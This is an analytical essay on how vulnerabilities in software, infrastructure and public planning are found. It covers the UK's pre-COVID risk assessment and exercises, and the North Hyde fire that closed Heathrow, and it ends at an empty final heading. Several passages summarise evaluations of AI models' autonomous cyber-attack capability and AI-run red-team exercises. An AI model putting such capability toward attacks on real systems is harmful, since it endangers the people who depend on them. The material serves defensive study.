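# Methods for Finding Unrecognized Societal Vulnerabilities Before Capable AI Systems Exploit Them

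## Unrecognized vulnerabilities and how to judge a search for them

An unrecognized societal vulnerability is a weakness in a system many people depend on. The people who could fix the weakness either do not know about it or do not realize it is serious. The system may be software, a power grid, a tax law or a check on who can order DNA. Engineers, officials and hackers have looked for such weaknesses for decades, using methods from expert panels to cash rewards for outsiders who report them. The work has become more urgent because AI models can now do much of it for anyone who runs them, including attackers.

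### Four states of knowledge

Some weaknesses are unknown to everyone. For example, a house may lose power on the coldest night of the year because the family is running the oven, the dryer and two heaters together for the first time. Each appliance works, and nobody had a reason to think about all four at once. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Jackson (2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow to explain why large systems produce such surprises. Perrow argued that failures in complex infrastructure interact in ways that are difficult or even impossible to foresee. Where the parts are tightly coupled, with little slack in time or capacity, operators may not understand an error, let alone respond to it. If Perrow is right, no search will find every such weakness. Jackson, who is writing about accidents caused by AI, concludes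 that firms and governments should invest in withstanding and recovering from failures.

Other weaknesses are known to specialists but not to the people who could act on them. Every mechanic in a town may know that the handbrake on one model of car slips, while the manufacturer, which alone could recall the cars, has never heard of it. More searching adds little in such cases because the weakness has already been found, but someone still has to tell the people who can act.

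A weakness can also be known but thought harmless, and that judgment can become wrong even if the weakness itself doesn't change. A garden gate that doesn't latch is only a nuisance until the neighbors dig a pond and the owners' grandchild learns to walk. The flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, that became public in October 2026 are a software example. Capable AI is likely to make many such judgments wrong, because people have often considered a weakness harmless when exploiting it was just too much work.

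Other weaknesses are known, serious and unrepaired, like a rotten stair rail that the landlord has known about since spring. They are no longer unrecognized, but they matter when judging a search, because a search that ends without a repair leaves the weakness in this condition, with more people aware of it than before. Such weaknesses also lead to a great deal of damage. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found even hackers linked to foreign states often got in through flaws that already had fixes, which the victims had not installed in time. The agency's head, Richard Horne, blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap".

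All four states describe what defenders know. An attacker may have known for years about a weakness that no defender suspects, and nobody can verify that any weakness is unknown to everyone.

### What capable AI changes

Searching for vulnerabilities used to take scarce experts a lot of time. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes a British pilot in which teams from nine government organizations spent a month running AI models over the government's published source code. The teams produced 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill. This comes to about £32 a finding, not counting the salaries of the people who checked them.

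The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, spent less still. For *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (2026), its staff used several models to test a working copy of their own research platform for two weeks, spending under £1,000 on tokens. For under £150, one model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. The route took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed it.

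Speed is harder to measure. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its test tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024; in November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded even the faster trend and nearly reached the limit of the test, whose longest task takes an expert 12 hours. The measure is rough because only six tasks take eight hours or more, and success on them does not establish how a model would perform against a real system with people defending it. The upward trend is still clear enough,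 and it has continued. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the NCSC told organizations to reassess their risk after two models solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

As searches get cheaper and faster, people also run more of them. Martin reported that by early November 2026, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project maintaining the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system most servers use, had patched more than a thousand in one month.

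Attackers get similar tools after a delay. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and after its release nobody can withdraw it or monitor its use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the best of these models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. One long simulated attack cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's closed models and an estimated $1.19 on the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Defenders who use the closed models therefore have a few months' head start.

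Official forecasts have mostly held up. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, and so raise the frequency and intensity of attacks. Software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026, but no matching rise in attacks appeared until the autumn. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported on 24 November that the NCSC had seen such a rise since September, at lower cost to the attackers, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. So far, attackers seem to have used AI mainly to exploit the backlog of known, unrepaired flaws more quickly.

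Views within the NCSC differ on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. In its annual review of November 2026, the NCSC said that defenders could have a lasting structural advantage, because they own the systems, can put sensors in them and can change them, but it warned that this advantage "is not a given". Two months earlier, Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, had argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The two views are compatible, because Chismon was describing what defenders can do now rather than the advantage they could have in the long run.

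Nearly all of this evidence concerns software. *Navigating the uncharted* (2025) introduced AISI's Societal Resilience team, which has a wider remit. The team studies where people are using advanced AI, who and what is most exposed to harm from it and why, and whether many small harms could build up into a wider crisis. It began with overreliance on AI for critical decisions (such as running energy grids), emotional dependence on AI companions, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. AI adoption would itself create several of these weaknesses. The team also chose to concentrate on harms it could feasibly track and mitigate, which is sensible for a new team but biases its work toward problems somebody has already noticed.

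### Five ways of searching

Horizon scanning is a structured search for early signs of future threats or changes. Panels of experts usually do it for a ministry or a health service. They read research, news and patents, question colleagues, and narrow a long list of possibilities by scoring or voting. Policymakers receive a short, ranked list of concerns.

Dependency mapping means recording which services rely on which others, to show how one failure would spread. Operators and planners have to do much of it themselves, because an outsider rarely knows which substation feeds which pumping station. A good map shows any single point of failure, a component whose loss stops a whole service.

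A red team is a group authorized to act as an adversary and test a system's defenses. Its members examine the system in operation, including its staff and alarms, and report how far they got and whether anyone noticed. AISI checked for detection in its own exercise. A basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the AI agent's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some.

In a bug bounty, an organization makes a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of security flaws. The outsiders choose where to look, within limits the organization sets. The organization receives separate reports that vary widely in quality, and it has to read all of them but pays only for the valid ones.

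AI-assisted vulnerability discovery uses AI models to find flaws and check whether they are real. The system's owners, independent researchers or an AI company may run the models, most often on source code, to get a list of candidate flaws. One team in the British pilot passed each body of code through six AI stages, with instructions to challenge the previous stage's conclusions, and then had a person check every line of the result.

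The boundaries are loose. AISI's exercise was AI-assisted discovery and a red-team exercise at once.

### Questions to ask of every search

A raw count of findings is a poor guide to how many unrecognized vulnerabilities a search has found. Departments in the British pilot already understood some of the 407 findings and had other protections in place, while other findings were new to them. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre did not publish how many fell into each group, so the number of previously unrecognized weaknesses could be anything from a handful to several hundred.

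Organizers usually don't know what a search missed. They can only tell if they have something to compare the results with, such as flaws they planted beforehand, a second search of the same area or a later disaster. AISI had a partial comparison because its staff tried three approaches on one platform. They credit the five-step route to an AI agent probing the running system and to a researcher steering a model by hand, but not to the model that read the source code, although that approach produced the largest number of alarming reports.

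A search should be judged partly by how many of its alarms are false, because each false one takes somebody an hour or a day to check. Reports therefore need triage, which means sorting the real from the false and the urgent from the minor. AISI's engineers found that many of the flaws a model had labeled "high" or "critical" were less serious or impossible to exploit in practice, and some were compromises the engineers had made on purpose. Only the most experienced staff could tell the difference. Reading source code with AI had looked like the cheapest approach at the start, but it took the most human time. This is probably the most useful result from either British exercise, because it shows that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to judging them.

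One measure of a search is whether the weaknesses it finds are repaired, and how fast. The departments in the pilot fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The Centre gave no repair times, and it conceded that "Finding isn't the same as fixing." The strain on repair crews will grow. In May 2026, Computer Weekly quoted a warning by Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, that organizations should prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes old flaws across all types of software. "We all have systems we can't patch," the NCSC's Paul Chichester said in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* (2026), and he advised defenders to design around them.

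Whether discovering a vulnerability makes people safer depends on who learns of it. Security researchers have developed customs, and a vocabulary, for managing who finds out.

### Disclosure and its hazards

A zero-day is a flaw for which no fix exists when it is found or first used, so defenders have had zero days to prepare. The danger becomes immediate once somebody has an exploit, a working method for using the flaw. A well-meaning finder normally chooses coordinated disclosure, which means privately telling the people who can fix the flaw, then publishing once a fix is ready or a deadline passes. Without the deadline, a company could ignore the report indefinitely. If several organizations need time to prepare, those told early may accept an embargo, an agreement to stay silent until a set date. After publication, administrators can look up the flaw by its CVE identifier, which marks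 its entry in the public catalog of known software flaws. Tax codes and power grids have no comparable catalog, and people who find weaknesses in them mostly have to improvise.

The period of silence is a bet that no one else will independently find the same flaw before it ends. Such rediscovery becomes more likely as searches multiply, particularly if many searchers run similar models over the same code.

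Publication carries its own risk. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper distinguishes several kinds, including data hazards, which come from specifics such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable adversary can work out, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard can arise when someone points out how potent already public information is.

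Attention hazards are a particular problem for anyone who looks for vulnerabilities. An adversary has countless ways to do harm and faces, in Bostrom's words, "a vast search task" in choosing among them. Defenders who produce a short list of their own worst weaknesses, such as a horizon scan or a red-team report, do that search for him, and the better they do it, the more the list helps him.

Secrecy is not a safe default either. Bostrom noted that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. He also declined to weigh these hazards against the benefits of openness, so his paper provides terms for discussing whether to disclose information but doesn't say how to decide.

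When AI searches are cheap, an adversary who can search for himself gains less from a published list, which weakens the case for secrecy. But he also needs less of a hint, because a model can help fill in the details, and this strengthens the case for secrecy. The decision whether to publish then depends largely on how long a repair takes. A software maker can sometimes ship a fix within days of learning about a flaw, but a grid operator waiting for new equipment, or a legislature amending a statute, may leave a published weakness open for years.

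## Horizon scanning: Britain before COVID-19

Organizations scan the horizon so that they can start early on repairs that take years. Before COVID-19, the British government had that time and largely failed to use it. From 2005 until the eve of the pandemic, its risk assessments ranked a flu pandemic as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. When a pandemic came, caused by a different virus, ministers all but abandoned their only pandemic strategy. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic and could compel officials to hand over documents and testify.

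### How a scan works

Suppose a town council wants to know what could trouble it in ten years. It asks twenty people who see different sides of the town to each send in two or three things they have noticed. A tree surgeon has found a beetle she doesn't recognize, a pharmacist keeps running short of a common antibiotic, and a bus driver has heard that the only firm able to repair the ticket machines may close. Horizon scanners call these observations weak signals because they are early, ambiguous hints that may come to nothing.

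The organizers merge the duplicates and send everyone the long list. Each member scores every item in private, typically for how much it would matter and how few people have noticed it. Because the scores are anonymous, the bus driver can give a low score to an item the mayor cares about. The organizers drop the lowest-scoring items, and the panel meets to discuss the rest. Members may change their minds, for instance if they learn that the beetle eats only a kind of tree the town doesn't have. Everyone then scores the items again in private, and the highest-scoring ones make up the final list. The basic procedure, called the Delphi method, dates from work at RAND in the 1950s.

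The procedure keeps loud members from dominating quiet ones, but it has weaknesses. Members can't score a signal that none of them has come across. Averaging the scores favors worries that many members share mildly over a worry that one member holds strongly and for good reason. The final list also gives each item only a line or two, whereas Britain's problems were in the details under the heading.

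### How Britain rates its risks

Britain's national risk assessment resembles a horizon scan. Government departments describe the risks in their own fields, and experts review the descriptions. Before the pandemic, the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, ran the process. It kept the full assessment classified, but from 2008 it released a public version, the National Risk Register.

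Officials describe each risk through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of an event that is still plausible. For a house fire, that might be a blaze that starts at night and destroys the upper floor, but not one that also coincides with a firefighters' strike and a frozen hydrant. Officials leave out anything too unlikely, which in 2014 and 2016 meant anything with less than a 1-in-20,000 chance of happening within five years.

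They then rate the scenario's likelihood and impact on scales that the government explains in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Likelihood runs from 1 (below a 0.2 percent chance) to 5 (above a 25 percent chance). This is the chance of the scenario happening within five years for accidents and natural events, or within two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because malicious threats change faster. Impact runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and depends on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy.

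In 2026 officials rated a pandemic 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which means a 5 to 25 percent chance within five years. The estimate was similar in 2018, when a briefing for the incoming health secretary, Matt Hancock, put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3 percent a year, or about 14 percent over five years.

Both ratings apply only to the scenario that officials choose. If they choose the wrong one, they can rate it carefully and still mislead everyone who plans from it.

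### Two scenarios for disease

Before COVID-19 the assessments contained only two scenarios for human infectious disease at a national scale. One was pandemic influenza, and the other was a new infectious disease of some other kind, which officials expected to stay small. Hallett gives the figures from three successive assessments, in which "casualties" means people harmed but not killed:

| Year | Pandemic influenza | Other new infectious disease |
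|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 deaths; half the population as casualties | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |
| 2016 | 750,000 deaths; 30 million casualties | 101 to 1,000 deaths; 2,000 to 10,000 casualties |
| 2019 | 820,000 deaths; 32.8 million casualties | 200 deaths; 2,000 casualties |

By June 2023 Britain had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19, over a thousand times the 2019 figure for a new disease.

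The figure of 200 had a weak basis. In February 2013 an expert committee advised the health department that an outbreak of a new disease was likely, but that it could offer no estimate beyond that. The department instead based its figure on data from SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and had only one confirmed case in Britain.

Officials also made opposite assumptions about control in the two scenarios. For a new disease, they assumed in 2019 that basic contact tracing (finding and following up the people a patient may have infected) would control the outbreak. For flu, they left countermeasures out of the estimate, and the 2011 national strategy held that containing a new flu virus would almost certainly be impossible. So nobody had a reason to prepare large-scale testing, tracing and quarantine, because existing teams were expected to cope with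 a small outbreak and the measures seemed pointless in a large one. COVID-19 was a large outbreak in which those measures could help, and the country had to build them from scratch.

Specialists knew of Britain's weakness before COVID-19, but the officials who could have repaired it had rated the threat from coronaviruses as minor. The World Health Organization put SARS and MERS, a deadlier coronavirus disease, on its 2017 list of diseases that urgently needed research. In 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen. Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness at the Inquiry, said that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020.

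They also believed they were prepared for it. Between 2008 and 2019 the assessments repeatedly mentioned a national contingency plan for SARS. When Hallett asked for the plan, the government produced only internal plans from two health agencies, and she was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

### Exercise Alice

On 15 February 2016, health officials held an exercise to rehearse their response to a fictional large outbreak of MERS in England. Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016) reports that the health department commissioned the exercise after the chief medical officer raised concerns about the country's ability to respond.

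The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. South Korea had had a real MERS outbreak the year before and had quarantined about 17,000 people, so the participants asked how it had managed. They discussed temperature checks at the border, whether officials could legally restrict people's movements, and whether hotels could house people in isolation. The exercise produced 12 actions, which included developing a MERS test with a plan to increase capacity, writing a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

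In one day, officials had identified much of what Britain would need four years later. But according to Hallett, the health department never assigned the 12 actions to anyone. Its most senior civil servant, Christopher Wormald, told her that staff had partly carried out some of them. They did not finish the South Korean briefing paper or the plan for quarantine. According to government records, no minister received the Alice report until December 2020, after someone requested it under freedom of information law.

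Local councils, which would have had to help isolate people, did not know about Alice. The Local Government Association, which represents them, first heard of it through the Inquiry in the autumn of 2022. Its chief executive, Mark Lloyd, said councils would have planned differently had they known that quarantine might be needed.

### Exercise Cygnus

Cygnus, held over three days in October 2016, was far larger. More than 950 people took part, from health services, government departments, prisons and local emergency planning groups, though only 8 of the 42 local groups were included. The participants worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario was set in the seventh week of a flu pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

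Cygnus started in week seven of a simulated pandemic, when the virus was already widespread, so participants could not practice stopping it. In an October 2020 statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2020), a minister confirmed that the organizers had not designed the exercise to consider other kinds of pandemic or ways of preventing widespread transmission.

The UK government's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. Hospitals expected to free beds by moving patients into social care, but social care would need a lot of support to take them. The report also found that some bodies had planned in isolation from one another and that the national plan was scattered across many documents. It set out 22 detailed lessons.

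Ministers, including the prime minister, Theresa May, discussed Cygnus in February 2017. They agreed to consider whether keeping non-essential workers at home would slow a virus. They also wanted detailed scenarios for pandemics with different characteristics, and asked officials to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. This work would have addressed some of what Cygnus had left out, but the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, a new body set up to do it, omitted all three items from its work plan. The ministers' committee never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. In June 2020, when the first wave of COVID-19 was barely over, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

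The Department of Health and Social Care described the same record more favorably in *Annex A*, writing that it had accepted every recommendation and that "actions on all 22" had been "taken forward". The two accounts are compatible if "taken forward" means started. Some of the work was useful. Officials had drafted a pandemic flu bill that ministers could adapt quickly in 2020, and had done some of the planning for excess deaths.

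As with Alice, few outsiders could check on progress. The Local Government Association obtained the Cygnus report only after another organization went to court in 2020, and the Royal College of Nursing and private care homes had no chance to learn from it. Secrecy might have kept a state planning a biological attack from learning about Britain's weak points, but it gave no protection against a natural virus, and it deprived the people running care homes of a warning they could have used.

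### Why planning centered on influenza

Flu was a sensible first worry. It had caused three pandemics in the twentieth century, experts across the Western world ranked it highest, and Hallett agrees that it is still the largest predictable threat of its kind. She criticises officials for saying "ready for flu, ready for anything" and treating preparation for flu as enough for every other pandemic.

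She thinks that officials gave too much weight to likelihood. When planners rank pandemics by likelihood, they focus on the most probable one and neglect the others, even though those may call for different equipment and skills. The 2009 swine flu pandemic also gave governments across Britain some false confidence because it was much milder than planners had feared.

Hallett also blames groupthink, saying that advisers had too little freedom to dissent and ministers did too little to question them. Sally Davies, the chief medical officer from 2010 to 2019, could not recall any debate about including other diseases in the 2011 strategy. No outside body reviewed the national risk assessment until the government commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to do so in January 2021. Hallett recommended that officials assess a range of scenarios for each risk and consider how to prevent emergencies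 as well as endure them. She also recommended that red teams from outside government regularly challenge officials' evidence and plans.

Challenge from outsiders may help less than she hopes. Most Western experts shared the officials' focus on flu, so a panel drawn from them might well have agreed with it. But health authorities in South Korea and Taiwan had learned from MERS and SARS that they could halt a virus with the right infrastructure, and a useful red team would have needed people like them.

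The government also had an internal critic in Mark Walport, its chief scientific adviser. In October 2013 he wrote to the prime minister that officials made uneven use of the risk assessment when deciding how to prevent emergencies. He raised the matter with Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014, and told the Inquiry that he had begun to sound "like a broken record". He had the standing and access that an outside red team would want, but nobody had to act on his advice.

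### Failing to foresee and failing to act

Britain was unprepared even for the flu pandemic that officials had foreseen, so poor foresight was not the whole problem. Most of the lessons from Cygnus concerned flu, and Britain had still not fully acted on them more than three years later. Several of the gaps, such as the lack of spare capacity in hospitals and social care, would have done harm in almost any pandemic.

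There was also a narrow failure of foresight. Officials knew that new coronaviruses existed and had rehearsed an outbreak of one, but they did not ask what would happen if such a virus spread as widely as flu. According to Hallett, nobody in the health department or Public Health England compared Alice with Cygnus and asked how the country might slow a new disease on a pandemic scale.

Hancock told the Inquiry that the main error was the "flawed doctrine" that a pandemic could not be stopped, and that preparing for flu rather than a coronavirus mattered much less. This is persuasive, because a plan to test, trace and isolate people during a flu pandemic would have been useful against COVID-19 too. Hallett pointed out that Hancock had been health secretary for about 18 months before the pandemic without changing the doctrine.

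Officials offered a serious defense. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, said it was unreasonable to expect the government to plan for everything. The system was supposed to build general capabilities and adapt them quickly. Writing several scenarios for each disease would have taken more staff than she had. Some witnesses went further and called COVID-19 a "black swan", an event no one could reasonably have anticipated. Even Whitworth and his fellow expert witness Charlotte Hammer thought it unreasonable to expect full preparation for an unknown disease on this scale, and Hallett agreed.

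The other part of the defense is that officials kept having to deal with more urgent work. From 2018 the government moved staff from pandemic planning to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. One official counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced the Cabinet Office to reorder its work. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that Yellowhammer had left Britain "match fit" for COVID-19 because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. The preparations had also improved officials' knowledge of supply chains and increased stocks of critical medicines.

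The shortage of staff explains only some of the delay after Cygnus, which had left a long and expensive list of work. Hallett found that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline even if Yellowhammer had not intervened. The shortage is a weak excuse in the case of Alice, because one official could probably have written the briefing paper on South Korea in a few weeks. Calling COVID-19 a black swan is not a good excuse there either, since the health department had itself commissioned a rehearsal for a dangerous coronavirus.

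Some allowance for hindsight is fair, though, because Hallett examined the preparations for the one risk that came true. Officials in 2018 had to divide their time without knowing which emergency would come first. If there had been a national blackout instead, an inquiry would have studied the power exercises, and the unfinished pandemic work might have looked like sensible prioritizing.

### A scan that its authors scored

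One pandemic can't show how well horizon scanning works in general. A better test is to check what became of each item on an old list, as conservation scientists did with their 2009 scan. That scan, published as *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, aimed to identify 15 emerging issues that could affect biodiversity but that few people yet knew about.

In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland and colleagues (2019) followed up the 15 topics a decade later, using the scientific literature and the news media. They judged that five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had become widely prominent and had widespread effects. They judged that six others had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged.

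Of the 15 topics, 11 had at least moderate effects, which is a good record given that they were chosen partly for their obscurity. The false alarms probably wasted little time or money, because listing a topic committed nobody to more than some reading and research. A government wastes much more when it stockpiles equipment for a threat that never arrives.

The score is still open to doubt, partly because the scanners assessed their own work. Coverage in journals and newspapers measures attention, which can far outpace any effect on wildlife, and publishing the list may have created some of that attention. The scan was also not compared with any alternative, and a single well-read ecologist might have picked 15 topics that did just as well.

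Following up the 15 listed topics can show how many became important, but not how many important topics the panel missed. Counting the misses is harder because a reviewer would need a separate list of everything that came to matter for conservation in the following decade. She would then have to decide which of those things were foreseeable in 2009, and which the panel had rightly left out because they were already familiar.

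The same way of scoring would give the British government too much credit. The 2017 National Risk Register listed a pandemic among the gravest risks, and one arrived within three years, so a reviewer would record a hit. She would have to read the underlying scenarios to discover that officials had prepared for the wrong kind of pandemic.

### Changes since the pandemic

Officials have since widened the pandemic scenario. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, covers pandemics from unknown pathogens as well as flu. In the accompanying guide, the government still describes one reasonable worst case, in which half the population falls ill, and adds that the real share could be higher or lower. At least in public, this isn't the range of scenarios that Hallett asked for.

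In its response to Hallett's report, the UK government said it had brought more outside challenge into the national risk assessment, created a single cabinet committee for resilience and designed a national program of exercises. In the autumn of 2025 it held Exercise Pegasus, its first national pandemic exercise since Cygnus, which simulated an outbreak of a fictional new disease. Hallett had called for a UK-wide exercise at least every three years. She wanted the government to publish a report within three months of each exercise and, within six months, an action plan saying who will carry out each step. If officials had followed that timetable after Exercise Alice in 2016, anyone could have seen by August that its 12 actions had no owners.

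AI first appeared in the Register in 2023, as Tech Monitor reported. The government treats it as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks separately from the Register. AI therefore has no score of its own on the Register's grid of likelihood and impact, but the officials responsible for each sudden emergency must show how AI could make it worse. For example, AI can automate the launching of a cyberattack and lower the skill it requires, according to the UK government's guide. The Register's 2026 edition has seven new risks, Defence Online (2026) reported, including interference in elections and other democratic processes, a cyberattack on water infrastructure, and a broad failure of digital systems.

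This arrangement is reasonable for harms that build up slowly or make a familiar emergency worse, but it suits a sudden emergency of a new kind less well. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In the Cabinet Office's reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) pointed to the chronic-risk entry and to a separate register of AI risks held by the technology department. A fast-moving AI emergency could fall between two categories that officials had drawn up for good reasons, as COVID-19 did.

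Timing is another difficulty, because officials assess cyberattacks over a two-year period. If the AI Security Institute's estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months continues to hold, the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete will double about five times in that period. A rating that was accurate in July could be out of date by the following spring.

AI could also help with the scanning. A model can process far more papers, patents and news than any panel, and it can draft extra scenarios with little effort, which would weaken Hammond's argument that her unit lacked the staff. Testing how well models pick out the signals that matter is harder. Running one on the literature of 2009 would not be a fair test if its training data included later text about microplastics. Better gathering of signals would probably have changed little for Britain, since scientists had already named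 the threat. A current model could have drafted Alice's missing paper on South Korea in minutes, but ministers would still have had to read it and pay for the laboratories.

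## Dependency mapping: the Heathrow power failure of 2025

Engineers who map dependencies work out what else would stop if a service failed, and for how long. They are less likely to make the mistake of Britain's pandemic planners, who prepared for the wrong virus, because a town that loses its substation has much the same problems whether the cause was a fire, a flood or a hacker. Late on 20 March 2025, a fire at the North Hyde substation in west London cut one of Heathrow Airport's three electricity supplies. The other two kept working, but Heathrow closed for most of the next day.

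### How engineers build a map

The engineers begin with a list of services. For each one, they record what it needs to run, what backup it has, how long the backup lasts and how long the service takes to restart. Then, on paper, they remove one item and follow the effects hour by hour.

Suppose one substation supplies three services in a small town:

| Service | Needs | Backup | Time to restart |
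|---|---|---|---|
| Phone mast | Power | 2-hour battery | A few minutes |
| Waterworks | Power | 6 hours of water in a tank | 3 hours |
| Dialysis clinic | Power and water | 24-hour generator, no stored water | 1 hour |

The substation fails at noon, and the repair takes ten hours. The phones go dead at 2 p.m. The taps run dry at 6 p.m., and the clinic has to stop treating patients even though its generator still has 18 hours of fuel. Power returns at 10 p.m., water at 1 a.m., and the clinic reopens at 2 a.m. Its manager had expected no interruption, having thought only about electricity. If the repair had taken two and a half hours, the waterworks would have restarted before its tank ran dry, and only the phones would have failed. A map without times would therefore be of little use here.

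Then someone mentions that the electricity company calls out its repair crew by mobile phone. If it hasn't reached the crew by 2 p.m., the repair may take much longer than ten hours. Engineers call this kind of two-way dependence between the phone network and the power supply an interdependency.

*Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) distinguishes four kinds of link between services. A physical link exists when one service needs what another produces, as a clinic needs water. A cyber link exists when a service needs information from a network, such as the signals that start a waterworks' pumps. A geographic link exists when services are close enough for one event to damage them all, like a water main and a phone cable that cross a river on the same bridge. Logical links are all the others, and they often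 involve human decisions. If the clinic closes, for example, its patients may drive to the next town and block the road a repair crew needs.

Geographic links are easy to miss because nothing flows between a cable and a nearby water main, and each owner's diagrams may leave out the other's equipment. At North Hyde, a fire in a single piece of equipment led to a blackout because of one of these links.

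### The fire at North Hyde

The most detailed account is the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances electricity supply and demand across Great Britain. NESO's own control room helped manage the incident, so it was not a complete outsider.

North Hyde had three large transformers, which reduce the voltage of electricity from the national network for local use. The two that carried the load dated from 1968 and stood next to each other. The third, a standby added in 2010, was about 30 meters away.

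North Hyde could normally lose any one transformer without cutting anybody off. When one of the old transformers failed and caught fire at 11:21 p.m., the standby took over immediately and nobody lost power. But the standby drew its electricity through the same circuit as the other old transformer, so that circuit was now a single point of failure for the whole substation. Twenty-eight minutes later, damage from the fire made the second old transformer's safety systems disconnect both it and the circuit, which cut off the supply to the undamaged standby.

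The blackout affected 71,655 homes and businesses. The local network company, SSEN, reconnected about 42,000 of its customers within an hour by rerouting power from other substations. It reconnected its last households by 12:24 the next afternoon. The sites affected included Hillingdon Hospital and four doctors' surgeries, though NESO heard of no harm to patients. Trains could not have reached one of Heathrow's terminals even if it had been open, because the fans and water pumps in the tunnel had stopped. Three large data centers lost the same supply but kept running on their own generators.

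Heathrow decided to close at 1:11 a.m. and stayed closed until early evening. Nigel Wicking, who represents the airlines there, told The Independent that the closure led to 1,300 cancellations that day and disrupted nearly 300,000 passengers. Travel Weekly's *Kelly Review into Heathrow shutdown says airport made right decisions* puts the number of passengers at 270,000.

### Warnings on record

The fire probably began when moisture caused a short circuit in a bushing, an insulated fitting through which high-voltage current enters a transformer. National Grid, which owns the transformers, had tested oil from that bushing in July 2018 and found a moisture level in the company's most serious category. Under its guidance, such a reading meant "an imminent fault", and engineers were supposed to replace the bushing. They recorded the reading but left the bushing in service for almost seven more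 years.

According to NESO, National Grid missed several chances to notice the problem. In December 2020 it issued a clearer procedure for oil samples but did not tell staff to review old results. It planned basic maintenance on the transformer for October 2021, October 2022 and September 2024, and postponed it each time for a reason that was sensible on its own. The first was riskier work elsewhere, the second was a problem with the neighboring transformer, and the third was a defect at another substation that made it unsafe to switch North Hyde off. The maintenance would not have included an oil test, but engineers could have done one while the transformer was off.

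In the meantime, staff surveyed the transformer every three months for heat and radio interference. These surveys can't detect moisture, but they may detect problems it causes. The December 2024 survey raised no concerns, and the next was due three days after the fire. National Grid also scored each transformer from 0 (perfect condition) to 100 (end of life). This one scored 12.7, because the calculation left out bushings on the grounds that they can be replaced.

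The fire-suppression system for the two old transformers had not worked since at least 2022. A risk assessment in July 2024 found that a fire "would not be suitably suppressed", and National Grid logged the repair as high priority but had not made it by March 2025. NESO could not determine whether a working system would have helped, and National Grid thinks an explosive failure would probably have overwhelmed or damaged it. Still, the company handled maintenance and fire protection separately, so nobody had to consider the combined risk to the site from a transformer overdue for maintenance and a broken suppression system.

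### Why Heathrow closed

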